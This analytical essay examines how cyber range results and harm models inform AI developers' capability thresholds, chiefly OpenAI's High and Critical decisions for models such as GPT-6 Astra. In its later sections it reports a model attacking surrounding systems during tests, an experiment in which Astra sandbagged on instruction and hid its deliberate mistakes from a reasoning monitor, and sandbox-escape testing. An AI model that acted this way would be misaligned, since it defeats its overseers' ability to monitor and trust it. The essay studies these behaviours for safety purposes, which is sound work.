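| Exploitation | 4 | 10% |
| Installation | 2 | 3% |
| Remote control of compromised machines | 3 | 6% |
| Final actions, such as theft or sabotage | 5 | 18% |

The shares add up to 100%, so they appear to be averages over all 13 attacks. If AI made weaponisation free and changed nothing else, the average attack would still cost 64% of what it did before. If reconnaissance were also free, the figure would be 45%. According to *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026), the AI company Magic sets its cyber threshold at a tenfold cut in the cost of attacks. A model could reach that threshold only by making most stages cheaper, which is a reason to test whole operations.

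Rodriguez and colleagues then tested Gemini 2.0 Flash, an early 2025 model, on 50 unpublished challenges related to the bottlenecks, and it solved 11. Its success rate was 40% on operational security, which includes evading detection, but about 6% on exploiting vulnerabilities. The team concluded that AI at that time mainly helped attackers work faster and at a larger scale.

That conclusion is out of date, but the method can still identify which improvements matter. Its weak point is using a success rate to estimate an attacker's costs. Solving 6% of exploitation challenges doesn't show how many days of expert work a model would save on a real attack. To measure that, an evaluator would have to time experts with and without the model. The survey also covers only attacks that caused, or could have caused, exceptional damage, and cheap, ordinary crime may have different bottlenecks.

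### SaferAI's estimates of expected harm

Making an attack cheaper doesn't necessarily increase the damage it causes, for instance if nobody wants to carry it out. The non-profit SaferAI led an attempt to estimate the damage. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) describe nine scenarios, each with a type of attacker, target and method. The scenarios range from phishing by amateurs to espionage by the most capable states, and include ransomware and sabotage of infrastructure.

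In every scenario, expected damage per year is the product of four factors: the number of attackers, the attempts each one makes, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage per success. Suppose 100 groups each make 20 attempts a year, succeed 10% of the time and cause $500,000 of damage per success. The expected damage is $100 million a year. If AI raises the attempts per group to 30 and the success rate to 15%, each an increase of half, the expected damage more than doubles to $225 million.

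To calculate an attack's chance of success, the researchers divide the attack into ATT&CK stages, all of which must succeed, and multiply the chances of success for each stage. They first estimate every factor for a world without useful AI, using incident data and expert review.

The researchers measured AI ability by scores on two benchmarks, Cybench, a set of 40 CTFs, and BountyBench, which contains 40 real vulnerabilities from bug bounty programs. They ranked the tasks by difficulty and asked experts to imagine attackers with an AI model that could solve every task up to a given difficulty. The experts estimated, for example, how often those attackers would gain initial access.

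The researchers approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine answered such questions for one scenario, ransomware attacks on small companies. With ten factors and five tasks per benchmark, each expert had to make 50 estimates. For each estimate, they gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lay within that range. They then discussed their answers in a workshop and revised them, a procedure known as a Delphi study.

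Repeating this for every scenario would have taken too long, so Claude Sonnet 4.5, playing five different experts, supplied the estimates for the other eight. A human expert checked these estimates for implausible values. A simulation then repeatedly drew random values from the estimates to produce a range of possible damage.

The AI models of late 2025 raised expected damage in seven of the nine scenarios, most of all in phishing, and lowered it in the other two, state espionage and ransomware attacks on large companies. Murray and colleagues attribute this decrease partly to the simulated experts, who often gave narrower ranges than the original estimates, which lowered the average. When they assumed that AI could solve every benchmark task, expected damage rose further. None of the four factors consistently explained the increases.

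These estimates are very uncertain. For ransomware attacks on small companies, the human experts predicted much larger increases than the simulated experts did, in some cases more than ten times as large. The average of the human estimates was also above the middle half of their predicted outcomes, because a minority of very high values pulled it up. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers to make decisions.

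The models also leave out improvements in defence and assume that attackers can get past a developer's safeguards. Both choices would tend to make the estimates too high. But the researchers didn't model rare disasters separately from ordinary losses, which could make the estimates too low, because one enormous attack might do more harm than years of routine crime.

### A 2026 successor based on range results

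By July 2026, AI models could solve about 93% of Cybench, so it could no longer distinguish the best ones. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, chose progress on The Last Ones as their main indicator instead. They keep a similar structure. The extra harm from AI for one type of attack is

(*N*₁ × *P*₁ × *h*₁) − (*N*₀ × *P*₀ × *h*₀),

where *N* is the number of attempts per year, *P* is the chance of success and *h* is the harm per success. The values marked 1 are those with AI, and the values marked 0 are those without it. The total over all attack types is then multiplied by an exposure factor, which is 1 for a model that the public can use through its developer's service. It is lower for a model with restricted access, and can be higher for one that people can download. The exposure factor brings in one of the links a range can't test, whether the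 wrong people can use the model.

*Global Cybercrime Damages* (Lukosiute, Halstead and Righetti, 2026), a report for the research organisation GovAI, estimates that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year. Starting from that figure, Anterola and colleagues find that a developer would have to cut exposure to about 1.5% of its level under a public release to keep the extra harm below $1 billion a year. This implies that a public release would cause about $67 billion of extra harm a year, which could count as catastrophic under California's AI law, where the threshold is $1 billion, but not under OpenAI's definition, where it is hundreds of billions.

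Anterola and colleagues chose most of the inputs themselves and call them illustrative. The range result is only a proxy for success against real victims. It may also soon stop being useful for comparison, because the leading US models had completed most of the steps by July.

They also propose a rule that doesn't depend on the dollar estimate. A model would need stronger safeguards once its completion rate on The Last Ones, within 100 million tokens per attempt, was statistically distinguishable from zero, meaning that the lower end of a confidence interval was above zero. With the method they chose, a single success always meets this test, so Kimi K3's one completion in ten attempts would be enough to require the safeguards.

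### Two routes to severe harm

Severe harm, as OpenAI defines it, could come from a huge number of ordinary attacks or one exceptional attack. Two past attacks fell far short of that scale. BlueDot Impact, which runs courses on AI safety, puts the damage from NotPetya, malicious software that spread around the world in 2017, at more than $10 billion. If "hundreds of billions" starts at $200 billion, severe harm would take about 20 attacks of that size. Colonial Pipeline paid a ransom of $4.4 million. Reaching $200 billion would take about 45,000 such payments, though the ransom leaves out the cost of the interrupted fuel supply.

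GovAI's *Estimating Global Yearly Cybercrime Damage Costs* estimates that ordinary cybercrime already causes about $500 billion in damage a year: roughly $200 billion in direct losses to individuals, $200 billion in losses and response costs for businesses, and $100 billion in extra spending on defence. On that estimate, a 20% increase would add $100 billion a year, and a 40% increase would add $200 billion. But GovAI's 90% confidence interval runs from $100 billion to $1 trillion, so an extra $200 billion could mean anything from a 20% increase to a tripling of the total.

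Whether this route counts as catastrophic depends on how the rules count damage. California's law counts damage from a single incident, so thousands of separate attacks would not reach its threshold, whatever their combined cost.

For cheap attacks, the most useful range result is the cost per success on ordinary company networks. A low cost matters much less for an exceptional attack, because the agent has to succeed against particular hardened or industrial systems.

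### What $100,000 of attempts would buy

The expected number of successful intrusions is the budget divided by the average cost per attempt, multiplied by the success rate. Suppose a criminal group has $100,000 and an agent that performs as GPT-6.2 Astra did on Zero Energy, where every completed run succeeded. Help Net Security gives a median cost of $168 per run. If the average cost is the same as the median, the group could expect about 595 successful intrusions.

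The other figures in this example are assumptions. On Zero Energy, the agent started with a connection to the network, so suppose the group has to pay $1,000 for a way into each company. Suppose the agent can defeat only half of the networks it enters, and the victim's security team has a 5% chance each hour of finding and removing it. An attack takes 15.4 hours, as the median run did. Sorting the stolen data and negotiating with the victim takes a person another 40 hours per company. The group's three people can work a total of 480 hours in the month before the stolen data loses its value.

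| Assumption added | Attempts | Expected successes |
|---|---|---|
| None: range result only | 595 | 595 |
| Access costs $1,000 per company | 86 | 86 |
| Agent can defeat half of the networks | 86 | 43 |
| 5% chance of discovery per hour | 86 | 19 |
| Staff can follow up 12 intrusions | 86 | 12 |

Halving the price of the model would now let the group afford only 92 attempts instead of 86, because access accounts for most of the cost. An agent that worked twice as fast would help more, raising the number of undetected intrusions from 19 to 29. If the security teams had a 20% chance per hour of discovering an intrusion, the group could expect only about one success. A developer that looked only at the cost of a run would miss these effects.

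The group's three employees can't follow up on all 19 intrusions they would get, so an agent that was better at intrusion would do no more damage unless it also took over the follow-up work. JADEPUFFER's agent did some of that work, but a person may still have to negotiate and collect the money.

If each of the 12 usable intrusions caused $1 million of damage, the total would be $12 million. Reaching $200 billion of damage would take 200,000 such intrusions. Under the same assumptions, attackers would have to enter about 880,000 companies, spend about $1 billion and find the equivalent of 4,200 people to work on the follow-up for a year. Criminals could pay for this out of their profits, so the expense might not stop them, but finding enough suitable companies and people would be harder.

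The damage per victim is the least certain figure. Anterola and colleagues cite 859,532 complaints to the FBI in 2024, with total reported losses of $16.6 billion, or about $19,000 per complaint. Many of the complaints concern fraud against individuals, so this average is a poor guide to what a company loses in an intrusion. But if the average loss were that small, it would take more than ten million successful intrusions to cause $200 billion in damage.

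### One exceptional attack on critical infrastructure

A single attack on the power grid could in theory cause comparable damage. GovAI's *Could AI Enable Catastrophic Cyberattacks on the US Power Grid?*, by Matthew van der Merwe, estimates that $100 billion in damage would require a blackout affecting about 100 million people for roughly a week. That is about 10,000 times as much disruption as any recorded cyberattack on a grid has caused.

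Van der Merwe examines attacks that physically damage critical equipment and attacks that start a spreading blackout and then keep the power off. He finds no single technical obstacle that AI could remove to make either kind of attack easy. The main limit seems to be the attackers' operational capacity. If this means having enough skilled people to prepare and coordinate many intrusions, autonomous agents could supply some of it, so cyber range results would still be relevant.

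An older report from the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR) is more pessimistic. It cites a scenario from the insurance market Lloyd's in which attackers cause a widespread blackout by disabling only 10% of the generators they target. It also says that security measures would probably not stop a determined and capable attacker. The two reports disagree less than they seem to, because starting a widespread blackout is easier than keeping 100 million people without power for a week.

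An attack that needs several successes at once depends heavily on reliability. Suppose attackers must disable ten control centres together, and the outcome at each is independent of the others. The newer Claude Mythos Preview had a 30% success rate on Cooling Tower, AISI's industrial range. At that rate, all ten attacks would succeed about once in 170,000 tries. At 95%, they would all succeed 60% of the time. If the centres shared the same software flaw, the outcomes would no longer be independent, and even an agent with a 30% success rate could do far better than this calculation implies.

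SaferAI's infrastructure scenarios also suggest that such attacks need greater ability. The simulated experts thought that in late 2025 AI could not yet meaningfully help with sophisticated exploits in attacks on large facilities. They expected that to change once a model could solve all the benchmark tasks. A language model produced these judgements, so they are much weaker evidence than a test on an industrial range.

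Computer worms, programs that copy themselves from one machine to another, fall between the two routes. *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* (Halstead and Righetti, 2026) models how AI might help attackers develop worms that destroy data, as NotPetya did. Attackers would need to build such a worm only once, and it could then reach thousands of organisations without an agent working on each one. Most ranges would not measure this danger because they test whether an agent can take over one network, while the damage from a worm depends on how many networks share the flaw it exploits.

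## How developers have used range results to decide on thresholds

A developer has to decide which capability level a model has reached before anyone can measure the harm it causes. The role of range results in OpenAI's decisions has changed. In 2025, OpenAI classified models below the High level partly because of their range results. In September 2026, it placed GPT-6 Astra at Critical mainly because the model could find new flaws and turn them into working exploits.

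### OpenAI's models of 2025

OpenAI explains its decisions in system cards, the safety reports it publishes with new models. The *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (17 July 2025) covers an agent that could operate a web browser and had a command line with limited network access. OpenAI treated the agent as High for biological and chemical risk, but not for cyber risk. In August, it made the same decision about the reasoning version of GPT-5.

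For the coding models that followed, OpenAI relied on three kinds of cyber test, according to VentureBeat's report on GPT-5.2-Codex: CTFs, CVE-Bench (a benchmark of published vulnerabilities) and OpenAI's own cyber range. Only the range required a model to carry out several connected stages of an attack.

GPT-5.1-Codex-Max improved on all three tests. According to OpenAI, it scored 76% on CTFs in November 2025, compared with 27% for GPT-5 in August. It also reached 80% on CVE-Bench. OpenAI had recently added harder scenarios to the range, and the model did not pass the most complex one. OpenAI called the model very capable in cybersecurity but kept it below the High threshold.

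At the time, OpenAI thought that a model would have to excel at all three tests to be High, but that excelling at them would not prove it was. A model that failed the hardest range scenario could therefore stay below High however many CTFs it solved. This fits badly with OpenAI's definition of High, which a model can also meet by finding and exploiting flaws that matter in real operations. If a model excelled at all three tests, OpenAI would need a harder test or would have to decide without proof.

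In December 2025, OpenAI announced that it was planning as though each new model could reach High. In Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says*, Fouad Matin of OpenAI said the main reason was that models could work for longer periods. He expected this to help with brute-force attacks, where an attacker keeps trying until something works. But he said a defended environment would catch these attacks "pretty easily", a claim that ranges without active defenders could not test.

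GPT-5.2-Codex then scored 87% on CVE-Bench, and OpenAI still placed it below High.

### GPT-5.3-Codex and the precautionary High level

On 5 February 2026, OpenAI decided to treat GPT-5.3-Codex as High. It had no definitive evidence that the model had reached the threshold, but it could not rule it out. OpenAI would now apply the High safeguards until it had reason to think them unnecessary, whereas in 2025 a model had stayed below High until its results were strong enough.

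Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, less carefully called it the first model that "hits 'high'" for cybersecurity (Fortune, 2026). His wording suggests a finding that OpenAI had not made.

The safeguards included training the model to refuse harmful requests, automated monitoring, and a programme that reserved advanced capabilities for trusted users. OpenAI's *Cyber Safety*, a page for software developers, adds that classifiers sent high-risk requests to GPT-5.2, which was less capable at cyber tasks. OpenAI also offered $10 million in credits to people building defensive tools with its models.

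External tests gave little evidence that GPT-5.3-Codex could carry out a long attack alone. It completed none of the scenarios in CyScenarioBench, Irregular's benchmark of multi-stage operations, and AISI later reported that it had failed all 15 attempts on The Last Ones. Irregular's *Model Evaluation* still found the decision to classify the model as High understandable. It described High as a conservative position that a developer may adopt when early-warning results suggest that a model could remove bottlenecks for attackers.

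Irregular's other findings support this reading. GPT-5.3-Codex notably helped moderately skilled operators, and it could speed up narrow parts of an expert's work, especially vulnerability research. A model that gets stuck when working alone can still save a criminal group time. The model's failures on the ranges were therefore good evidence that it couldn't replace the group's members, but weak evidence about whether it could make them more productive.

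A month later OpenAI extended the precaution beyond coding models. Its *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) describes GPT-5.4 Thinking as the first general-purpose model with safeguards for High cyber capability.

### Large gains within one level

Models at the High level differed widely in their ability to carry out long attacks. Irregular's CyScenarioBench results show how much that ability changed between February and September.

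| Model | OpenAI's cyber level | Scenarios completed at least once | Average success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | High, as a precaution | None | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | High | 6 of 10 | 27% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Critical | 9 of 10 | 59% |

The rise from no scenarios to six did not change the level. This is consistent with OpenAI's framework, because the Critical level requires novel strategies against hardened targets, and a model can get much better at long attacks without meeting that standard. But a reader who knew only the level would have missed most of the progress.

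### "Cannot rule out" for Astra

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI applied the same reasoning one level higher, announcing that it could not rule out Critical capability for Astra. It had reached that conclusion only the night before. It cited internal evaluations from "the past few days" and expert assessments, but published no scores.

OpenAI described its new controls, such as restricted access to networks and tools. Automated monitors would read Astra's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before acting, and alert security staff who could interrupt a run. OpenAI also promised to recommend controls to the outside organisations that ran its riskier tests.

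Announcing quickly has an advantage because a new range can take months to build, as Zero Energy did, and a developer that waited for one would meanwhile be training and using a model that might be Critical. The disadvantage is that outsiders could not judge whether the warning was justified until September.

### The evidence for Critical

OpenAI had previously been unable to rule out the Critical level, but by 1 September it believed that Astra met it. Its announcement cites both conditions for that level, but the evidence it gives concerns the first condition, which is about zero-day exploits.

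The headline result was a perfect score on ExploitBench, the set of 41 known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine. The Indian Express' *OpenAI’s new Astra model can code better* gives GPT-5.6 Sol's score as 78.5%. For each flaw, a model receives a short description, the code that fixed it, and both the vulnerable and repaired programs. The model must then build an exploit, earning partial credit for intermediate results and full credit for running code of its choice on the target.

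The perfect score is less impressive than it looks, for two reasons. First, one full success in five attempts earns full marks for a flaw. A model with an independent 70% chance of success on each attempt would get full marks on all 41 flaws about 90% of the time. Second, some of these flaws may have been in Astra's training data. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a task in which the model could not exploit the flaw it was given, but then recalled a different published flaw in the same software and used that to take control.

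To reduce the second problem, OpenAI built another version from 20 serious flaws that became public between June and August 2026, after Astra's training data ended. Astra ran code of its choice on the target much more often than GPT-5.6 Sol and used far less text. It also found two zero-days and used them in its exploits. Astra could not have recalled these from its training data, so they are better evidence for the first condition than the perfect score.

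OpenAI then had its own experts test Astra on widely used products. The model received a goal, the source code and standard research tools. It could search the web and direct up to 64 copies of itself, called subagents. The experts monitored the tests for safety and checked the results, but OpenAI did not allow them to suggest ideas or steer the research.

Astra broke out of a browser's protections after 29 hours. The experts then found that this copy lacked some of the security features in the public release, so they asked Astra to adapt the attack. Astra succeeded against the public release 12 hours later. In a separate test, Astra took 12 hours to find several unknown flaws in a hardened operating system and use one of them to go from an ordinary account to full control.

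Another test, Sandbox Bench, used 22 challenges based on the kinds of software OpenAI uses to contain its agents. Astra solved 10 and GPT-5.6 Sol solved one. All but one of the flaws involved were zero-days. OpenAI says its real systems have more layers of protection than the test, but the result still matters for safety because a Critical model could use the same skill to escape its own test environment.

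### How well the evidence fits the first condition

The published evidence supports some parts of the first condition better than others. The model clearly found zero-days and developed working exploits. It needed very little human help, although the experts told it to try again on the official browser.

The criterion "many hardened real-world critical systems" is harder to show. As described, the expert tests covered one browser and one operating system. Irregular's work adds flaws in other products, including mobile phones and a widely used database system. OpenAI has not said how many systems would count as "many".

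Irregular and OpenAI also reported different results against hardened products. Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and it ran its browser test with one of the browser's main protections switched off. OpenAI's experts reported a complete attack on the official release of a browser. Both could be right if OpenAI gave Astra more time and more subagents, or if the companies use "hardened" differently. OpenAI withheld the names of the products because they might still be vulnerable, so independent researchers cannot yet resolve the discrepancy.

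The Critical decision is still defensible, because Astra's results were strong enough that waiting for proof of every part of the definition would have been risky. But OpenAI's statement that Astra "meets" the threshold is stronger than its August position, and the evidence for "many" systems is weaker than the evidence for exploit development.

### Where the range evidence came in

The system card's chapter on cyber capability includes no range run by OpenAI. The company had retired its CTFs and CVE-Bench because models had become too good at them, and the replacements mostly test exploit development and reverse engineering. The closest thing to a range is Irregular's CyScenarioBench. Astra averaged 59% on it, which shows a large improvement in long operations but doesn't show that the model devised novel strategies against hardened targets, which the second condition requires.

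At Harrow Optics, the September evidence suggested that Astra could find an unknown flaw in the browser on a staff laptop, but it was much less informative about whether Astra could get from there to the lens designs without help.

On 1 December, AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra had reached its objective in all 11 completed runs on Zero Energy, a range with a hardened network and no planted route. If OpenAI had required a completed range for Critical and waited for this one, Astra would have spent its first three months of public use without the safeguards that level requires. Meeting either of the level's conditions is enough, so the exploit evidence allowed OpenAI to act earlier.

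OpenAI has continued to test for the Critical threshold since then. Its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (17 November 2026) has one section for evaluations that inform the Critical cyber assessment and another for results that are only informational.

### Irregular's role and interests

Irregular was the only outside organisation whose results appear in the Astra card's chapter on cyber capability, so its independence matters. It has a commercial interest in good relations with developers, who control access to unreleased models, and in its report it thanks OpenAI for its commitment to testing and security. Irregular also develops defences, so it benefits if customers take AI cyber threats seriously.

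The first of these interests could make Irregular reluctant to embarrass OpenAI, while the second could encourage it to emphasise danger. The findings in its Astra report suit neither interest very well. Irregular concluded that offensive use of Astra could pose a meaningful risk to real systems, but it also reported the failures against fully hardened targets.

It also found almost no progress in evasion, where Astra succeeded in 52% of attempts, compared with 51% for GPT-5.6 Sol. On vulnerability research and exploitation, success rose from 85% to 100%. These tasks are short, so they can't show how long Astra would go unnoticed in a monitored network. But the results suggest that Astra improved mostly at finding and using flaws, and that Matin's argument about defended environments might still apply.

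An independent laboratory could test this by repeating a sample of Irregular's challenges. Until one does, most of the public evidence for the Critical decision comes from OpenAI and a company that worked with it.

### The halt clause and what OpenAI did

The April 2025 framework requires OpenAI to halt further development of a Critical model until it has specified safeguards and security controls that meet a Critical standard. OpenAI slowed its work in several ways but never stopped all development of Astra.

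| Date in 2026 | OpenAI's action |
|---|---|
| After the Hugging Face incident in July | Paused some frontier training for two weeks, including some for Astra |
| 7 August | Could not rule out Critical; paused internal Astra work that did not meet stricter controls |
| 28 August | Restarted a large training run for future versions of Astra |
| 1 September | Placed Astra at Critical and judged its safeguards sufficient for release |
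| 3 September | Began releasing Astra, with limits on cyber use |

The two-week pause was a response to the Hugging Face incident, which did not involve Astra. OpenAI used the time to strengthen the isolation and monitoring of its training systems, then continued smaller-scale work. It held back the large run until it had set stricter requirements for the model's training environment. Some smaller experimental runs were still on hold in September.

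Some press accounts made the pause sound more complete than it was. The summary line of *OpenAI warns about how good Astra model is at cracking cybersecurity* (Fadilpašić, 2026) describes Astra as having been "paused a month ago", but the pause announced in August applied only to activities that fell short of the new controls.

Whether OpenAI followed its own clause depends on when the clause began to apply. OpenAI can argue that Astra was not Critical until 1 September, and that it had the necessary controls in place by then. It can also argue that the clause requires specified safeguards, not a pause of any particular length, and that OpenAI specified stricter controls on 7 August.

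A critic can reply that OpenAI had already treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High only because it couldn't rule that level out. Under the same practice, the halt clause would have required all work on Astra to stop on 7 August until the controls met a Critical standard. OpenAI was still introducing the controls then, and the framework did not yet define that standard.

The critic's reading is closer to the purpose of the clause, which is to prevent a company from developing a dangerous model before working out how to contain it. OpenAI's reading is compatible with the wording. The public cannot fully check the outcome under either reading, because OpenAI's leadership based its decision that the safeguards were sufficient on an internal report that the system card only summarizes.

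OpenAI's framework never defined Critical as the level at which a model would be unsafe to release publicly, though Axios had described it that way in December 2025. OpenAI placed Astra at Critical and judged its safeguards sufficient for release in the same announcement.

### Release with restricted cyber access

OpenAI considered three catastrophic scenarios when planning its safeguards against misuse of Astra: a worm that spreads through widely used software, an attack on industrial systems or other critical infrastructure, and an intrusion into international finance that causes billions of dollars in damage. These resemble the routes to severe harm that researchers have modelled, but no range result in the system card measures how likely any of them is.

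The main protection against misuse is limiting who can use which abilities. The standard version of Astra can review code for security problems but refuses more advanced requests, such as writing an exploit to demonstrate a flaw. Daybreak Blue, a programme for verified defenders, relaxes these limits. The table shows how often Astra completed different types of request under each kind of access.

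| Type of request | Standard access | Daybreak Blue |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstrating that a flaw can be exploited | 2.4% | 92% |
| Simulating attacks to test a network's security | 7.4% | 76.9% |
| Arbitrary advanced cyber requests | – | 3.5% |

The difference between the columns shows that the safeguards can withhold most of this help from ordinary users. This protection depends heavily on verification, because an attacker who took over a defender's account could get much of what the standard version refuses. OpenAI lists account takeover among the threats it planned for, and it requires individual members of the programme to turn on additional account security.

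OpenAI also tried to break its own safeguards. Its automated searches found new ways to get help with exploit development, and it then took steps to block them. Four outside companies found no bypass that met OpenAI's criteria for a serious one. This is encouraging, but the companies had limited time, and many more people can look for weaknesses after release.

To guard against unauthorised actions by Astra itself, OpenAI added a monitor that inspects Astra's reasoning and behaviour and can stop a task. It also set a trap based on the Hugging Face incident. In tests with very hard tasks and no cyber safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to attack surrounding systems in 56% of cases, while Astra never did. This is evidence of what Astra tends to do, which a range score does not measure. OpenAI cautions that the lack of failures in these tests does not guarantee the same behaviour elsewhere.

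In Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools*, OpenAI acknowledged that the restrictions would prevent some legitimate work by organisations trying to fix their own vulnerabilities. It has since given defenders more options, launching GPT-6 Cyber on 5 November. The headline of *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber* (Riley, 2026) describes it as an Astra model built to keep vulnerability research "in scope".

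### How the same results would count at Anthropic and Google DeepMind

Other developers could reach different decisions from similar evidence, because they define their thresholds differently. Before version 3.0 of its policy, Anthropic's definition covered sophisticated, destructive attacks. Claude Sonnet 4.5's completions of the Equifax simulation would have been weak evidence that the model met that definition, because it exploited a well-known old vulnerability and destroyed nothing.

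Claude Mythos Preview's three completions of Cooling Tower come closer to meeting the definition, since an attacker who controls industrial equipment can damage it. But the definition doesn't specify a completion rate that would meet it, so Anthropic would have to judge how sophisticated the attack was and how much destruction it could lead to.

Google DeepMind's critical level depends on how much harm a model adds, and its 2025 tests of Gemini 2.0 Flash covered separate stages of an attack. A model that fails to complete an end-to-end operation could still have reached the critical level, because help with one expensive stage might be enough. Completing the whole operation would be a good reason to issue an early warning.

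That warning, like OpenAI's decision about GPT-5.3-Codex, lets a company act before it has proof. Google DeepMind responds to such a warning by assessing the model more closely and drawing up a plan, whereas OpenAI applied its High safeguards at once. OpenAI's approach gives more protection if the warning is correct but causes more unnecessary refusals if it is wrong.

### Models that OpenAI placed below Critical

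On 22 September, OpenAI released two cheaper models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, and treated both as High. They therefore have the safeguards OpenAI developed for GPT-5.6, but not the full set it added for Astra. If a low score understates the ability of a model like these, the model could be released with too few safeguards.

OpenAI's tests of Astra give a reason for caution, because the company concluded that it probably couldn't reliably catch a model that tried to underperform in secret. It instructed Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol to underperform deliberately, a behaviour known as sandbagging, on a multiple-choice test of dangerous knowledge. Both lowered their scores from 84.8% to 68.9%. When OpenAI also told them to hide this from a monitor that read their reasoning, the monitor still caught nearly all of GPT-5.6 Sol's deliberate mistakes, but fewer than 11% of Astra's.

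Astra did this because OpenAI told it to, and the experiment gives no evidence that any model has deliberately failed a cyber range. GPT-6 Sol is also much worse than Astra at controlling its written reasoning, so the concern applies less to it. But evaluators often rely on an agent's reasoning to find out why it failed, and they may not always have it. When AISI tested Astra on long simulated cyber operations, up to 80% of the reasoning summaries were missing.

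## What failing or completing an end-to-end attack shows about a threshold

Suppose a developer tests a new model on a version of Harrow Optics with patched software and no passwords left in files. The model fails all ten attempts, and the developer concludes that it is below a cyber threshold. This conclusion depends on five premises:

1. The model failed the range.
2. The test drew out the model's full ability.
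3. The range is no harder than the threshold requires.
4. The threshold requires full autonomy.
5. The finding will hold for as long as the model is in use.

In *Safety case template for frontier AI*, Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024) show how a developer could set out reasoning of this kind. They call it an inability argument, because the developer claims that the model couldn't cause the harm even without safeguards. The developer gives evidence for each claim and lists the ways it could be wrong, so critics can identify exactly which step they dispute.

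Goemans and colleagues also suggest that future work could attach a probability to each claim. If the developer is certain that the model failed and has independent 90% confidence in each of the other four premises, the whole argument has about a 66% chance of holding (0.9⁴). The model might be below the threshold even if a premise is false, so 66% is a minimum for the probability that it is below, but that is still low for a decision about severe harm.

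### What ten failures can rule out

A model that fails all ten attempts at an attack may still have a success rate well above zero. If its true rate is *p* and the attempts are independent, it will fail all ten with probability (1 − *p*)¹⁰. That probability is 5% when *p* is about 26%, so at 95% confidence the result is compatible with any rate up to about 26%.

| Result | Compatible success rates (95% confidence) |
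|---|---|
| 0 of 5 | Up to 45% |
| 0 of 10 | Up to 26% |
| 0 of 29 | Up to 10% |
| 0 of 299 | Up to 1% |
| 3 of 10 | About 7% to 65% |
| 12 of 12 | At least 78% |

These bounds apply only to attempts made under the same conditions. GPT-5.3-Codex failed The Last Ones 15 times, but only five of those attempts had the larger token budget. The bound for an attacker with that budget is therefore 45%. Fifteen failures with that budget would have lowered it to 18%.

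Developers could afford many more runs. The median cost for GPT-6.2 Astra on Zero Energy was $168 per run, so at that price 29 runs would cost about $4,900 and 299 about $50,000. Developers would also need more copies of the range or more time.

The logs can make a small number of failures stronger evidence that a model can't complete the attack. Ten failed runs score zero wherever they stopped. But if all ten stopped at the first machine for the same reason, the model probably lacks a skill it needs, and an eleventh attempt would probably fail too. If they stopped in ten different places, with several near the end, the next attempt might well succeed.

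### When an attacker can try again

OpenAI does not set a minimum success rate for its High or Critical level, so it is a matter of judgment whether a model that succeeds in 10% of attempts has automated an attack. There is good reason to take such a model seriously, because it would have a 65% chance of succeeding at least once in ten independent attempts.

This reasoning is weaker if each failed attempt has some chance of alerting the victim, who then shuts the attacker out for good.

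| Chance that a failure ends the attack | Chance of success within ten attempts |
|---|---|
| 0% | 65% |
| 20% | 34% |
| 50% | 18% |
| 100% | 10% |

An alarm lowers the attacker's chances only if someone acts on it, and it protects other companies only if the targeted company shares what it learned.

Repeating an attack also helps little if the model reliably beats some networks and never beats others. An evaluator can check for this by running several attempts on each of several networks.

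### Whether the test drew out the model's full ability

OpenAI tries to approximate the full capability that attackers in its threat model could get from an AI model. It tests with the most capable settings, a version of the model that almost never refuses requests, and the best available scaffold. If OpenAI plans to release the weights, testing may also include fine-tuning, which is further training on examples of a task.

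These conditions are a good reason to trust the result when a closed model fails. Most criminals would have to use the public version, with its refusals and monitoring. If the model fails after evaluators have removed those obstacles, an ordinary criminal with a similar budget will probably fail too.

The same test is less reassuring about a well-funded state. Goemans and colleagues point out that a state may have a private collection of vulnerabilities and could use it to fine-tune a model better than evaluators can. They recommend that evaluators match their effort to the attacker. For the most capable attackers, evaluators should keep improving the instructions, tools and training until further work brings little gain. Even then, some attackers will have unpublished improvements.

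A model could also fail on purpose. In 2024, Goemans and colleagues thought the leading models were very unlikely to be capable of such deception. That assurance is now out of date, because in a later OpenAI experiment Astra hid most of its deliberate mistakes when told to. The experiment doesn't show that any model would do this unprompted.

Fine-tuning a model to imitate successful attacks is a partial check on whether it is hiding its skill, because the training should make the skill hard to keep hidden. But the training needs good examples, and there may be none for a range that no person or model has completed. OpenAI's framework also allows evaluators to assume a conservative upper limit on the model's ability instead of relying on its score. On a range, they could count any step that the model abandoned without a clear reason as one it could have completed.

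### Whether the range has the right difficulty

An evaluator learns more when a model fails an easy test than when it fails a hard one. If a model cannot complete The Last Ones, it is unlikely to be able to take over a hardened network. Goemans and colleagues advise developers to test the least demanding ways of causing harm first, because a model that can't manage those probably can't manage the more difficult ones.

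By contrast, GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt on Zero Energy, yet OpenAI treats the model as High. A developer that used Zero Energy as its only test for the High level would have rated the model too low. High refers to "reasonably hardened" targets, and the NCSC's reviewers could not find a complete way through Zero Energy, so it may be much harder than that.

A range can also be difficult for reasons unrelated to the threshold. The planted path may be broken, or an agent tested offline may lack a manual that any attacker could download. Goemans and colleagues add that commercial pressure gives evaluators an incentive to choose tasks the model does badly on. They suggest having outsiders review the tasks and comparing the model with people of known skill. The model's failure is informative if a trainee can complete the range in a week, but if professional teams fail too, the range may be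 too hard for the threshold.

Even a range of the right difficulty tests only intrusion, so OpenAI's exploit conditions need separate tests.

### The person who fills the gap

Some thresholds require autonomy. OpenAI's attack condition for Critical covers a model that works from only a high-level goal, so a model that needs an expert's help halfway through doesn't meet it. But Google DeepMind and Amazon count help that a model gives a person, and the victim suffers the same damage whether the model acts alone or helps an attacker.

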